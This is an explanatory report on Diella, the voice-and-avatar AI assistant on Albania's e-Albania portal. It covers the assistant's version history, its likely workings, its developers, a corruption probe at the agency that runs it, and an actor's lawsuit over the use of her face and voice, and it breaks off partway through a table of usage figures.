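# Diella before the ministry: the AI assistant on Albania's e-Albania portal

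## What was launched on e-Albania in January 2025, and what came before it?

On 19 January 2025, Albania's government launched Diella, an AI assistant, on e-Albania, its online portal for public services. Users could ask about a service out loud, and an animated woman in traditional Albanian dress answered in Albanian. The name comes from *diell*, the Albanian word for sun. Most people outside Albania first heard of Diella eight months later, in September, when Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a "minister" and the avatar addressed parliament, as Semini (2025) reported in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*.

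### The portal and the agency that runs it

e-Albania opened in 2015. Citizens and businesses log in, apply for a service and, in many cases, download the finished document from the same site. The portal now offers more than 1,200 services, covering things like identity papers, business permits and taxes. AKSHI, the National Agency for Information Society, runs it. AKSHI is the Albanian state's IT agency, and by the end of 2023 the government was also using AI to speed up the work of joining the European Union, much of which consists of translating EU law and fitting Albanian law to it. Linda Karçanaj directed the agency when it built the assistants. When Rama later introduced her successor, Igli Tafa, to the staff, the Albanian Government credited them and Karçanaj with the country's "digital revolution".

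The portal didn't matter very much for its first five years. In a speech published by the government as *Tirana Hosts the Regional Conference “Shaping the Future of GovTech”*, Rama called pre-pandemic e-Albania "an almost insignificant entity", with few services and even fewer users. When Covid-19 arrived, people needed to deal with the state without seeing an official in person. By the time of the speech, Rama counted 3.2 million users.

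At another event, which the government reported in *Albania Making Rapid Progress in Modernizing Public Administration Through Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, he gave bigger numbers: 3.3 million users and 49 million services since 2020, with over 95% of public services online. He asked the audience to imagine 49 million people waiting in line and said those queues were all gone.

These figures come from the government and need some care. The portal has more users than Albania has residents. Rama said the total includes Albanians abroad and businesses, so it looks like a count of accounts. The figure of 49 million queues is based on the assumption that every click on the portal replaced a trip to a counter. That can't be quite right, since people request more documents when doing so is free and takes a minute. Rama also cited an international audit that found savings of 620 million euros, or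 a little under 13 euros per service, which he attributed only to shorter queues and saved time. The government's draft AI strategy gives the same 620 million but lists abolished fees first, followed by saved trips and queues.

An assistant would be useful on a portal like this because citizens take over part of the clerk's job when a service moves from a counter to a website. At a counter, they can describe their problem in their own words to a clerk who knows which form they need. On the portal, they have to find the right entry among more than a thousand, under whatever name the administration gave it, and fill in the form themselves. This is hardest for people who seldom use computers, who are often the people who relied on the counter most.

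e-Albania uses a digital seal in place of a rubber stamp on documents that people download. The seal shows that a state body issued the document and that nobody has altered it since. Such seals generally rely on a pair of cryptographic keys. The issuer's system computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key that only the institution holds. The recipient can compute the fingerprint again and check it against the signed one, using a public key that anyone may have. If someone has changed even one letter, the two no longer match.

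A digital seal authenticates the institution and the file, but it does not show whether a clerk, a web form or a chatbot handled the request. On its official page on Diella, the Albanian Government (2025) describes documents from the platform that "carried its digital seal" and presents this as a new standard in Albanian administration. The wording suggests that the assistant had its own seal, though "its" may refer to the platform. Either way, the document's legal weight comes from the state body whose key creates the seal, and software that applies the seal does so on that body's behalf.

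### Virtual Assistant 1.0

Diella was not the portal's first assistant. At the end of 2023 the government held a ceremony to present a chatbot called Virtual Assistant 1.0, which it put on e-Albania on New Year's Eve. In his speech, published by the Albanian Government, Rama was already calling the program a "virtual public servant", available day and night, including holidays, before the portal's assistant had an avatar or a ministry.

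Virtual Assistant 1.0 worked only in writing. Users typed a question, and the chatbot replied with guidance on the service and how to apply for it. Users then had to apply themselves.

The chatbot used a large language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can interpret requests and reply in ordinary language. Karçanaj said in a social media video that AKSHI had developed the chatbot with Azure OpenAI, SeeNews reported. Azure OpenAI is a Microsoft cloud service that lets customers use OpenAI's language models in their own software. AKSHI did not train its own model for the chatbot. SeeNews gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as examples of the models the service offers, but this doesn't establish which model answered questions on e-Albania. The government credited a collaboration between AKSHI and Microsoft's AI team. AKSHI did not disclose the project's cost.

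At the same ceremony, Rama described the assistant's next version. He said that after an introductory period with the public, it would gain sound and image and would "carry out the whole process" of an application instead of only guiding people through it. Citizens would ask for a document and receive it without physical contact with any office. Rama was confident that this would be ready in the coming year. The government said more firmly in its announcement that Virtual Assistant 2.0 would become operational within 2024 and would complete the whole application by itself. Rama also hoped to bring the assistant to the government's "co-governance" platform, a separate channel between citizens and the state.

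Giving the chatbot a voice and a face is an easier promise to keep than having it complete applications. A voice and a face mostly require adding programs around the language model, which still writes the answers as before. One program turns speech into text, and others read the answer aloud and move the figure's mouth. To complete an application, the software has to pull the right data about the right person, fill in a form, deal with missing attachments and submit something with legal effect. A wrong answer from a chatbot wastes someone's time, but a wrong application filed in someone's name leaves the state with a false statement from that person, and it isn't obvious who is responsible.

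### The launch on 19 January 2025

Virtual Assistant 2.0 was due by the end of 2024 and came less than three weeks late. Rama introduced it on Facebook on a Sunday morning with a greeting from the new assistant. A2 CNN's *Diella", Rama presents the new virtual assistant with voice and image* (2025), the fullest same-day account, reported that "the new virtual assistant 2.0" would answer users in real time from that day, with voice and image and in simple language. The figure wore the costume of Zadrima, a region in northern Albania, and Rama's post called her the user's assistant from Zadrima, fresh out of AKSHI's AI "incubator". Like the first version, it used Azure OpenAI and Microsoft's latest models.

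A2 CNN also reported that users could log in to e-Albania, open the Virtual Assistant and send a voice message about the service they wanted. The assistant identified the service, even if the user didn't know its official name, and answered at any hour using information from the public institution. Over a million questions and answers from the first chatbot had helped to improve the new one. AKSHI called the new assistant another success in its digital transformation.

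The article went up at 10:48 that morning, before anyone outside AKSHI could have used the assistant for long. It is therefore very good evidence of what the government announced, but rather weak evidence of how well the assistant worked.

The announcement is unclear on an important point, whether Diella could already carry out services on the first day or only explain them. In the English version of Rama's post, the assistant "for several months will be ready" both to help people on the platform and to perform services for them "with a single prayer". This is plainly a clumsy translation. "Prayer" is presumably the Albanian *lutje*, which also means a request. Read literally, "for several months" means the feature would work for a few months and then stop, which is unlikely to be what Rama was announcing. But the Albanian preposition *për* can mean "in" as well as "for" before a length of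 time, so the post probably means that Diella would be ready to perform services in a few months.

That is a guess about the wording, but later evidence supports it. The best is the government's draft AI strategy, *Strategjia Kombëtare e IA-së 2030* (National AI Strategy 2030), which was later put out for public consultation. It dates the first feature of this kind to April 2025, three months after the launch, when "Diella 3.0" began letting citizens obtain more than 50 official documents by voice command alone. So on 19 January people most likely got a talking guide to the portal, while the other half of the 2023 promise, to do the work for them, had yet to be met.

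It wasn't fully delivered in April either. Issuing a certificate on command is the easy case, since the state already holds the information and only has to print it with a seal. The draft strategy, which has figures for the first half of 2025 and so can't be older than that summer, still uses the future tense for online applications, which Diella "will" fill in through simple spoken conversations. In October 2025, a month after the promotion to minister, a photo caption in DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) described the Diella of the portal as a smiling avatar that greeted users with simple answers. The caption isn't based on a test of the system, but it is at least a description from outside the government.

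Rama presented the rest on 31 October 2026. According to Gazeta Shqip's *Rama prezanton “Diellën 4.0”, cilat janë risitë*, he told Albanians to download the app and say "Diella, do the service for me", then listen to music while the assistant worked. This is more or less what he had described at the ceremony in 2023, 34 months earlier, when he expected it within a year. It also arrived on a small scale. Two days later the public broadcaster RTSH put the number of services that people could carry out through Diella at 19, in a report by Sheshi (2026), *E-Albania lehtëson aksesin në shërbime, 19 prej tyre tashmë mund të kryhen*. On a portal with more than 1,200 services that is under 2%. (The 50 documents of April 2025 and the 19 services of November 2026 look like they clash. They probably count different things, certificates on request in the first case and whole procedures in the second.)

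### Which version was which?

Other accounts of Diella often give a different history, in which a text-only chatbot called "Diella 1.0" appeared in January 2025 and "Diella 2.0" added the voice and avatar some months later. Digital Watch's *Diella 2.0 set to deliver 83 new AI assistants* gives roughly this version, with a public-service chatbot in January and the voice and traditional dress added in 2.0.

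Diella could speak when it launched in January 2025. A2 CNN's report of 19 January is enough to show this, since it describes spoken answers, an avatar and a costume, under the name Virtual Assistant 2.0. The government's page on Diella gives the same day as its date of birth and mentions voice and visuals in the same sentence. The draft strategy also places the voice and image in version 2.0 and dates version 3.0 to April 2025, so even without the other two sources, the voice must be older than April.

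The official numbering, put together from these sources, runs like this:

| Version | Date | What was new | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Assistant 1.0 | End of 2023 | A chatbot for typed questions | Albanian Government |
| Virtual Assistant 2.0 (Diella) | 19 January 2025 | Voice and an animated figure | A2 CNN |
| Diella 3.0 | April 2025 | Over 50 documents by voice command | Albanian Government |
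| Diella 4.0 | 31 October 2026 | A whole service on one command | Gazeta Shqip |

This mistake is easy to make because the version numbers began with the "Virtual Assistant", and the name Diella was introduced only at 2.0. Someone who assumes that Diella started at 1.0 may look for a text-only Diella, find the text-only assistant from the end of 2023, and misdate it to January 2025. Other accounts add to the confusion by reserving the label "Diella 2.0" for the ministerial version of September 2025.

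The government has added to the confusion. Its draft strategy retroactively applies the name "Diella" to the virtual assistant launched at the end of 2023, a chatbot that had neither a voice nor a face. Its page about the minister dates Diella's start to January 2025. Both dates are defensible if the two assistants are treated as one product, but a reader who finds only one of them will get Diella's age wrong by a year. Rama's July 2026 post on the project's history, which appears in Koha Jonë's *Rama sjell historinë e zhvillimit të “Diellës”* (2026), has no version numbers or launch dates in its text. It does list the 3D figure among the later additions to a base of Albanian-language AI, which is true if the history starts in 2023 but misleading if it starts in 2025.

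Some later references date another article in the same newspaper, about Rama presenting Diella, to 23 July 2025. This could suggest a second launch that summer, but the date may be an error. The headline describes Diella as the AI woman from Zadrima who "will serve" on e-Albania, which fits January much better than July, when the assistant had already been on the portal for six months. If Rama did present Diella again that summer, the software had been talking since the winter.

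## How did Diella work, and who built it?

A citizen who asked Diella for something in 2025 saw an animated woman on the screen, but several programs probably handled the request, and some of them had little to do with AI. The public accounts describe what the citizen did and received, but give little detail about how the system processed the request. The way such assistants usually work is a decent guide to that part, but it doesn't prove what AKSHI did.

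### One request, step by step

Suppose someone needs a paper that shows who belongs to their household. The official name is "family certificate", but they don't know that. (The example is invented. The government's draft AI strategy says people could obtain more than 50 documents by voice from April 2025, but its passage on Diella doesn't list them.)

According to A2 CNN's launch report, users log in to e-Albania, open the Virtual Assistant, and then send a voice message. The login identifies whose certificate the portal should fetch. In the usual design, the assistant works inside that logged-in session, so the language model doesn't have to identify the speaker, and users can't get a neighbour's papers by claiming to be the neighbour. The report doesn't confirm that Diella relied on the login in this way, though it very likely did.

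Users then say what they want. The use of voice messages is also documented, but the software that processed them isn't. A separate program most likely turned the recording into text, although some of OpenAI's models could already process audio directly. Mistakes at this step affect every later step, and the considerable differences between northern and southern spoken Albanian can make them more likely.

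The assistant then has to find the right service. Diella didn't need the service's official name, and that feature would help our citizen most. There are two common ways to build it. The simpler is to give the language model the question and the full list of services and have it choose. With more than 1,200 services, developers more often run a search first. A program converts each service's description into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the citizen's sentence and picks out the few services whose numbers are closest. The language model then chooses among those few, or the assistant asks the citizen a question if two of them fit. This is how "a paper that shows who lives with me" can lead to "family certificate" although the two phrases share no words. A2 CNN's report doesn't say which method AKSHI used.

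According to the same report, the assistant then "receives information from the public institution" and answers. This could be general information about the service, such as the fee and the required papers, or the citizen's own entry in the civil register. General information is enough to answer a question, but issuing a certificate requires the register.

The simplest design would be for the portal to query the register on the assistant's behalf. The Albanian Government's draft strategy attributes part of e-Albania's savings to the high degree of "interoperability" between electronic services, meaning that state systems exchange data with each other. The assistant would only have to pass on the name of the service. The citizen is already logged in, so the portal can query the register just as if they had clicked the button. This would also help protect privacy, since the language model on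 Microsoft's cloud would receive the spoken request but not the family's record. This is a guess at how AKSHI built it.

Finally, if the citizen asked a question, the figure speaks the answer. According to the draft strategy, if they asked for one of the documents that the voice feature covers, they receive it with e-Albania's digital seal and need only voice commands to get it.

### Answering, guiding and issuing

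The walk-through includes three tasks the assistant can do: answer a question ("Do I need an appointment?"); guide someone to the right service, where they fill in the form themselves; or have a document issued. The first chatbot, in 2023, could already do the first two in writing. The document feature followed in April 2025.

News reports tend to be imprecise about what Diella did. In his Associated Press report on the avatar's speech in parliament, Semini wrote that Diella had helped users "get access to about 1 million digital inquiries and documents". This figure combines questions and documents, which the government counts separately, and documents are a very small part of the total. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which retells a New York Times article, describes the assistant as helping people apply for services online and thereby removing corrupt officials from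 the delivery of documents. Any such effect would come from the portal, since citizens who use e-Albania without opening the assistant also avoid dealing with those officials in person.

The draft strategy goes further and says Diella "generated" the documents. More likely, the portal's existing systems generated them and Diella only passed on the request.

A certificate has to match the register exactly, and a language model writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, which is a very poor way to produce someone's date of birth. The portal already had a working system for issuing sealed documents, and there was no reason to replace it. Even *Diella*, a short profile that presents the assistant as a bold step for Albania, describes documents as issued "from the platform".

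If that's right, the assistant added only a new way of asking. It's a bit like phoning someone by voice command in a car, where the car recognises the name and the phone network carries the call.

### "Just a chatbot"

Besmir Semanaj, who has worked in information technology for 17 years, told DW in October 2025 that Diella was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". He thought AI could support decisions in government if people trained and monitored it properly, but complained that the public didn't know what data Diella used or who was responsible for maintaining it.

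Rama has made a similar point. At the presentation of Startup Albania, a platform for start-up grants, he said that Diella only processes data quickly and gives immediate answers, according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" he told the audience. He was responding to what he called misconceptions about the virtual minister, and he didn't mention Semanaj. The critic and the prime minister agree that the software decides nothing, but they disagree on how much importance to give it and whether the government has explained it well enough.

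This is easy to believe about the portal. There is hardly anything to decide about a family certificate, because the register either lists someone as a member of the household or it doesn't. It is harder to believe about the grants, because Rama said in the same presentation that AI would process the start-ups' applications, and a program that sorts or scores applications can influence the outcome quite a lot, even if a human signs at the end. But the AI for the grants is a different system from the one on the portal and has a different job.

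If the draft strategy is right about the voice commands, calling Diella "just a chatbot" was slightly unfair by October 2025, because it could also trigger the issuing of official documents. The description "not an autonomous system" is more accurate. An autonomous system would work out its own steps towards a goal, whereas fetching a certificate on request takes only a short sequence that programmers can fix in advance.

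The label fits less well now. Version 4.0, which Rama presented on 31 October 2026, fills in forms and applications on e-Albania, as Vox News' *Prezantohet Diella 4.0, Rama* (2026) reported. Rama promised that the finished service would arrive after a few minutes' wait. For those of the 19 services aimed at pensioners, the assistant asks some questions, such as whether the person is in the country or abroad. Form-filling assistants generally check which fields the state can already fill from its records and ask the user only for the rest.

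Vox News also mentioned identification "with the eyes", which most likely meant ordinary face recognition on a phone. Two days later, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi*, Rama wrote that people could enter e-Albania with Face ID or a fingerprint once they had activated the option. He addressed that post to "dear parents and grandparents" and promised that Diella would help them step by step, from finding the service to filling in the forms.

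On 31 October, Rama had described the assistant as filling in the form for people while they listen to music, which is more than helping them fill it in. Perhaps both descriptions are true, and the assistant fills in most of the form but stops to ask questions. The two articles relay Rama's own presentation, and neither outlet reports testing the assistant, so it's hard to tell how much the grandparents would still have to do.

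### AKSHI, Microsoft and OpenAI

According to reports, OpenAI made the language models, Microsoft supplied them through its Azure cloud, and AKSHI's AI laboratory wrote the workflows and scripts. A workflow is a fixed sequence of steps, such as checking the login, identifying the service, sending the request to the portal and returning the file. Scripts are the small programs that carry out those steps. The workflows and scripts turn a general language model, which has no information about a particular citizen's papers, into an assistant for e-Albania.

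Renting a large language model from Microsoft let AKSHI, an agency in a small country, launch Diella about a year after its first chatbot. AKSHI pays a fee for each use and avoids the very high cost of training its own model. But it depends on Microsoft, which can retire or replace a model. AKSHI then has to check that the Albanian answers are still right.

When Rama named Diella a minister in September 2025, an AKSHI official said that the agency had created it in cooperation with Microsoft, using up-to-date models and techniques to guarantee accuracy, according to the news agency AP. No language model guarantees accuracy. The software around it can make errors less likely, for instance by letting the assistant answer only from official descriptions of services, but the official's statement doesn't describe what AKSHI did.

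"Cooperation" is also a broad word. It could mean that AKSHI bought a cloud subscription, or that Microsoft's engineers worked with AKSHI's programmers for months. The government had credited the first chatbot to work with Microsoft's AI team, which suggests more than a subscription. But these descriptions all come from the Albanian side, which has an obvious interest in having a famous partner.

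Rama credited AKSHI's own staff when he introduced the agency's new director, Igli Tafa, to them. "Diella is a product of Enion, Linda and others here who work with them," he said, according to the transcript published by the government's Media and Information Agency, *Presentation of the New Head of the National Agency for Information Society*. Linda is Mirlinda Karçanaj. Rama gave no surname or position for Enion. The speech was meant to cheer up a shaken agency, and he also promised the staff the highest salaries in Albania, so some flattery was likely. But his remark supports the account in which AKSHI's employees did the work on the Albanian side.

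Rama also mentioned Nvidia, the American chipmaker, in that speech. He had held a video call with the company the day before, and said it was ready to become a partner for Diella and would soon send a team. He did not say that Nvidia had helped build the assistant that went online in January 2025.

### What the government has not explained

Semanaj's complaint about transparency has a good deal of support. DW reported in October 2025 that since Diella's debut as minister, the government had given no details about the assistant's training data, code or human supervision.

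OpenAI chose the training data for Diella's underlying model, and AKSHI may not know much about it. A2 CNN says that more than one million questions and answers from the first chatbot helped to create the improved version, but the launch report doesn't say how. AKSHI staff may have just read through them to see what people asked and where the chatbot failed. Or AKSHI may have used them to adjust the model itself, a process called fine-tuning, in which case things that citizens typed into a government website became training material. The privacy questions are much more serious if AKSHI fine-tuned the model.

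The exact model is unclear as well. The launch announcement mentions Azure OpenAI and Microsoft's latest models, but doesn't name a particular one. The draft strategy names no model in its passage on Diella, though it mentions GPT, OpenAI's family of models, as part of a different tool that helps the Ministry of Justice find overlaps between laws. The launch report also gives no price and doesn't name a contractor for the animated figure. A procurement notice or a Microsoft publication may contain some of these details, so they are not necessarily secret, although AKSHI did withhold the cost of the first chatbot.

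For users, the most important missing information is how well Diella worked. The draft strategy claims an accuracy of over 97% for the tool that translates EU laws into Albanian. For Diella, it reports how many requests the assistant processed and how many documents it issued, but not how often it understood people correctly or sent them to the wrong service. A high number of requests can even be a sign of poor performance, if people have to repeat them.

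Under the government's own rules, some of the missing information should already exist. In July 2024, the Council of Ministers adopted a methodology and technical standards for the use of AI, which provide for an assessment of each system's possible effects on privacy, security, discrimination and human rights. According to the draft strategy, this assessment has to happen before any AI system goes into use. The version of Diella with voice and image went online in January 2025, so there should be an assessment of it. The strategy describes the rule and Diella one after the other but doesn't mention an assessment of Diella. Publishing the assessment would answer a large part of Semanaj's complaint.

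### The investigation of AKSHI's leadership

AKSHI maintains Diella, and its former leadership is now under criminal investigation. On 16 December 2025, after about a year of preparatory work, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime (SPAK) made public a case against eight officials and businessmen, according to Wikipedia's *AKSHI public procurement scandal*. Tirana Times reported that Karçanaj and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were among those under house arrest.

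Prosecutors say that a criminal group rigged at least twelve of the agency's tenders in favour of its own companies. According to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*, they accuse two men of creating the group and using violence and hostage-taking to manipulate the tenders, and both men escaped arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the journalists' network OCCRP, adds that prosecutors allege kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than 40 million euros in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

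No court has ruled on these accusations. Rama told AKSHI's staff that he hoped Karçanaj would "emerge clean" and that this was for the courts to decide, though he also complained that the justice system presumed people guilty.

Diella's own development was not among the tenders in question, according to IntelliNews. But the same agency, under the same director, built the assistant and awarded the contracts in the case. This is awkward because Rama later put the avatar forward as a remedy for corrupt tenders, but it isn't evidence that anyone built the assistant corruptly.

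Reports disagree on whether the two officials have been "charged". Koha wrote in the month after the arrests that they had not been formally charged, while IntelliNews wrote in August 2026 that they had been charged but nobody had been indicted. Probably the prosecutors had notified the suspects of the accusations without yet sending anyone to trial, and the English terms don't correspond exactly to the Albanian procedure. On 6 October 2026 Karçanaj appeared at SPAK's offices and was still under investigation, according to *Skandali tek AKSHI/ Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* (2026), a report on the news site Albeu. She was accused of violating the equality of bidders in tenders and taking part in a structured criminal group.

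## Why does Diella wear traditional dress, and whose face and voice does it use?

Diella's folk costume comes from Zadrima, a plain between the northern towns of Shkodër and Lezhë. Its face and voice are those of Anila Bisha, an Albanian film and theatre actor. She agreed to their use under a one-year contract, and in February 2026 she went to court over how the government had used them since.

### The costume and the name

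Women's festive dress from this part of Albania generally includes a long white shirt, an apron, a wide belt and a headscarf, with a lot of embroidery, much of it red. The animators may have simplified this traditional costume for Diella. A2 CNN called the Zadrima costume one of the most distinctive in the country but didn't list its parts. The same report calls the assistant "Diella Zadrimore", roughly "Diella, the woman from Zadrima", so the region was part of the character from the first day.

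Diella also works as a woman's name, and it may be a small pun on Sunday. The Albanian for Sunday is *e diel*, one letter away from *diell*, the word for sun, and Rama introduced Diella on a Sunday with a post that began by wishing people a happy Sunday and ended by wishing them a peaceful one. The timing may also have been a coincidence.

In A2 CNN's account of the launch, neither Rama nor AKSHI gives a reason for the costume. A possible reason, though only a guess, is that many of the people who most needed the assistant were elderly, and a woman in familiar dress may put them more at ease than a text box does.

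A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, offers a more political interpretation. It argues that the government wanted to "fuse heritage with digital aspiration" to appeal to Albanians at home, the large diaspora in countries like the United States, Germany and France, and economic partners as far away as the Gulf and China. Appealing to the diaspora is plausible even for the portal, since Rama counts Albanians abroad among its users. Appealing to foreign partners makes much less sense for January 2025, because an investor in Dubai had no reason to request a certificate in Albanian through e-Albania. That aim fits Diella's role as minister in September 2025 far better, but the costume was already in use before then.

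According to the commentary, many people abroad felt pride in a modern, confident Albania, but the experiment seemed remote to citizens at home, particularly in rural regions with poor internet access. Diella's costume comes from the countryside, but a villager with a weak connection would probably have been better off with the 2023 text chatbot, which needed less data.

Another complaint is that one region's dress now represents the whole country. According to the Lowy Institute, observers have asked whether Diella's clothes will change to reflect other Albanian costumes and modern identity. The government doesn't seem to have answered them. Global Government Forum's *Albania introduces AI-powered minister to end corruption in public procurement* (2025) still described the Zadrima costume in September, eight months after the launch.

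The complaint is fair but hard to avoid, because Albanian folk costumes are regional and any choice leaves out most of the country. But an animated figure's clothes are fairly easy to change, and the portal could let users choose a costume from their own region. Modern clothes would have avoided the problem, but the figure could then belong to any government in Europe.

### What Bisha agreed to

Most of what the public knows about the contract comes from Bisha, her lawyer and her court filing. In the filing, she says she signed in December 2024 and allowed her image and voice to be used for the e-Albania assistant for one year (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, DW). AFP's *The woman fighting to reclaim her face from Albania's 'AI minister'* (2026) dates her agreement to early 2025. December is more likely, because the assistant went online on 19 January and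 AKSHI needed her recordings well before that.

Bisha told AFP that she stood for hours during the recording and spoke without a break, so that the developers could capture every sound and every movement of her mouth. They needed this much material because nobody knows in advance what users will ask, so the assistant has to say sentences she never recorded. Developers usually train a speech program on the recordings until it can read any text aloud in the same voice. Similarly, an animation program matches each sound to a mouth shape and strings the shapes together to fit the sentence. AFP doesn't describe AKSHI's software, but Bisha's account of the sessions fits this method.

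Diella can generate speech in Bisha's voice that she never said. An actor in a film or an advertisement can read the script first and turn the job down, but Bisha had no script to read. Her protection was the contract's limits on where and for how long others could use her voice.

She told AFP that she was delighted to do the job at first and that many people congratulated her on Diella.

The other party to the contract is less clear. Himara.gr's *Albania's AI Minister in court for impersonation* reports that, by her account, she signed with a company called Aleat, and that the contract ran until 31 December 2025 and covered only the assistant on e-Albania. Aleat is best known for producing Albanian identity cards and passports. But she sued a company called Apel. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) describes Apel as state-owned, whereas Shehu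 refers to an unnamed "private company involved in producing the avatar". Perhaps Apel took over Aleat's contract. That would explain the two names, but not the disagreement about ownership.

These companies are the best available lead on who made the animated figure, but not proof, because a company can sign an actor and leave the animation to someone else.

### How she learned of the new role

On 11 September 2025, Bisha was watching live as Rama presented his new cabinet and introduced a minister with her face. She told Shehu that she laughed at first and didn't understand what would follow. In the Reuters article *Albanian actor sues government for using her image as "AI minister"*, Bytyci and Goga (2026) quote her as saying that she smiled and said it must be a joke.

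She stopped finding it funny a week later, when the avatar addressed parliament. "I was in shock, I cried so much," she told AFP. The speech was new to her, like everything the avatar says, but this one was political and came from the government. As Shehu says, an assistant answers technical questions, while a minister speaks for the state.

In October, Rama told a conference in Berlin that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, one for each of his members of parliament. The Tirana Times also quotes him calling her "my daughter" and "very loyal to her father". He was at least half joking. But the avatar has the face of a real woman, Bisha, who had no say in the joke, and AFP reports that she was disgusted.

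She says strangers now call her Diella and treat her as a member of the government. "People who don't like the prime minister, now they also hate me," she told Reuters. Mark Marku, a dean at the University of Tirana who also teaches journalism, told Shehu that people who license their likeness for one purpose don't give up their beliefs or political position. Being identified with Diella is also a professional problem for an actor, because audiences have to be able to see her as someone else.

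Bisha also says that AKSHI filed a "patent" on her image and voice without telling her, and that this affected her ability to work, according to AFP's *Actor behind Albania's AI 'minister' wants her face back*. "Patent" is probably the wrong word, because patents protect inventions. AKSHI may have registered the figure as a trademark or a design, which would protect Diella from imitators. That might worry an actor who looks and sounds like the registered figure, but AFP doesn't say what AKSHI filed or which jobs she lost.

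She spent months trying to reach the government before she went to court. AP reported that she decided to take legal action after nobody answered her request for a meeting.

### The case in court

In the second week of February 2026, Bisha asked the administrative court in Tirana for a temporary order to stop the use of her image and voice until a final ruling. AP reported at the time that the claim for damages would come later, in a separate suit. Headlines that said she was suing for a million euros mixed up the two steps.

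According to Shehu and the Tirana Times, she named the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, the company and Rama as defendants. Other reports name fewer defendants. The million euros is for moral damages, meaning harm to the person rather than lost income.

Her case rests mainly on data protection. Elton Peppo, who teaches law at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that the essence of it is "the violation of personal data". Copyright is less useful because it protects works such as films and books, not faces. Albanian law follows the EU's data-protection rules, under which a person's image and voice count as personal data. Anyone who collects such data must have a definite purpose and keep to it. Peppo said that any use beyond the agreed purpose or period is a breach.

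If Bisha describes the contract correctly, she has two arguments. The first is that the contract covered only the e-Albania assistant, as her lawyer, Aranit Roshi, says. In that case, the breach began in September 2025 with the cabinet presentation. The second is that the government kept using her face and voice after the contract ran out. The Statesman's *Albania’s first ‘AI minister’ may soon have to go ‘faceless’* also reports this argument. It applies only from January 2026, but it would also cover the assistant on the portal, the one use she agreed to. The Tirana Times reports that, according to Bisha, the contract also explicitly obliged state institutions to protect her personal data, including her image and voice.

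The government could reply that Diella is a single product that Rama merely promoted to minister, and EU-style rules do leave some room for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one. But an actor who agreed to let their likeness help people find forms could hardly have expected it to address parliament on behalf of the government. It's also hard to see how the government could answer the argument from time, unless someone extended the contract or it contains a clause that nobody has mentioned.

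The amount Bisha is seeking is harder to justify. Roshi told Reuters that a request for 1 million euros is reasonable because state institutions face penalties of up to 21 million euros for data violations. But a fine punishes the institution and normally goes to the state, while compensation depends on the harm to the victim. Bisha would have to show that she suffered a million euros' worth of harm, and the maximum fine is little evidence of that.

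Manjola Hasa, head of the government's Media and Information Agency, gave the official response. Vox News' *The government reacts after actress Anila Bisha requested the suspension of "Diella"* (2026) quotes her as saying that Albania is a free country where people may take legal action against the government, but that "the claim has no basis" and the court would decide who was right. Reuters and AFP quote the government as calling the lawsuit "nonsense", and the Tirana Times has "meaningless", most likely different translations of much the same statement. Hasa didn't address the contract, including whether it covered the ministerial role or had been renewed.

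AP compared the case with that of Scarlett Johansson, who said in 2024 that a ChatGPT voice sounded "eerily similar" to hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said it wasn't Johansson's. The two sides in Albania disagree about what Bisha's permission covered, but they don't seem to dispute that the face and voice are hers. A court can largely settle the disagreement by reading the contract.

In its first decision, on 23 February 2026, the administrative court rejected her request to suspend the use of her image, AFP reported three days later. AFP didn't give the court's reasons. Courts generally grant such orders only when waiting would cause harm that a later judgment can't repair, and urgency may have been hard to show because the avatar had already been a minister for five months. The refusal let the government keep using her face in the meantime, but it didn't settle whether the government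 had broken the contract or the law.

Roshi said he would file the main suit, including the claim for a million euros, within days. Bisha said she was prepared to go as far as the European Court of Human Rights, which generally takes cases only after national courts have finished with them. It is unclear whether the main suit has gone ahead or a court has ruled on it.

A separate case about Diella ended that autumn when the Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition lawmakers to annul the decrees behind the appointment, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reported on 8 October. In its full decision a month later, the court described Diella as an AI platform and not an official, according to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026). Bisha's contract was not at issue, and the ruling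 probably doesn't help the government against her, since her complaint is about what the public saw and heard, whatever Diella's legal status.

AKSHI could replace Bisha without interrupting the service. It could give the assistant another actor's face and voice without changing the language model, or go back to text. It is also unclear whether AKSHI has done so, and whether the Diella 4.0 that Rama presented in October 2026 still looks and sounds like Bisha.

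## How much was Diella used before its promotion to minister?

On 11 September 2025, Rama announced that Diella would join his new cabinet as the minister in charge of government contracts, as Gánem (2025) reported in *Albania Appoints AI-Generated “Minister” To Fight Corruption*. President Bajram Begaj approved the cabinet four days later without Diella on the list. According to DW, Article 2 of his decree instead made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". (In AP's *Albania's leader says his new anti-corruption 'minister' is an AI* (2025), the announcement falls on Friday the 12th. Rama may well have talked about it on both days, and one day hardly changes an average over eight months.)

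Foreign newspapers and broadcasters repeated figures on the portal assistant when they covered its promotion to minister, and those figures are still most of what the public knows about its first eight months.

### The figures and their wording

The government published two numbers on its official page about Diella. The day after the announcement, the Indian broadcaster NDTV gave slightly different numbers in *Meet Diella, World's 1st AI-Made 'Minister' Tasked With Curbing Corruption* (2025) and credited them to "official figures". Semini gave a single round number in his report on the speech to parliament. The only figure for the older text chatbot comes from A2 CNN's launch report.

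| What it counts | Exact wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual Assistant 1.0, about a year | "recorded more than 1 million questions/answers" | A2 CNN |
| Diella, interactions | "had registered 972,000 interactions" | Albanian Government |
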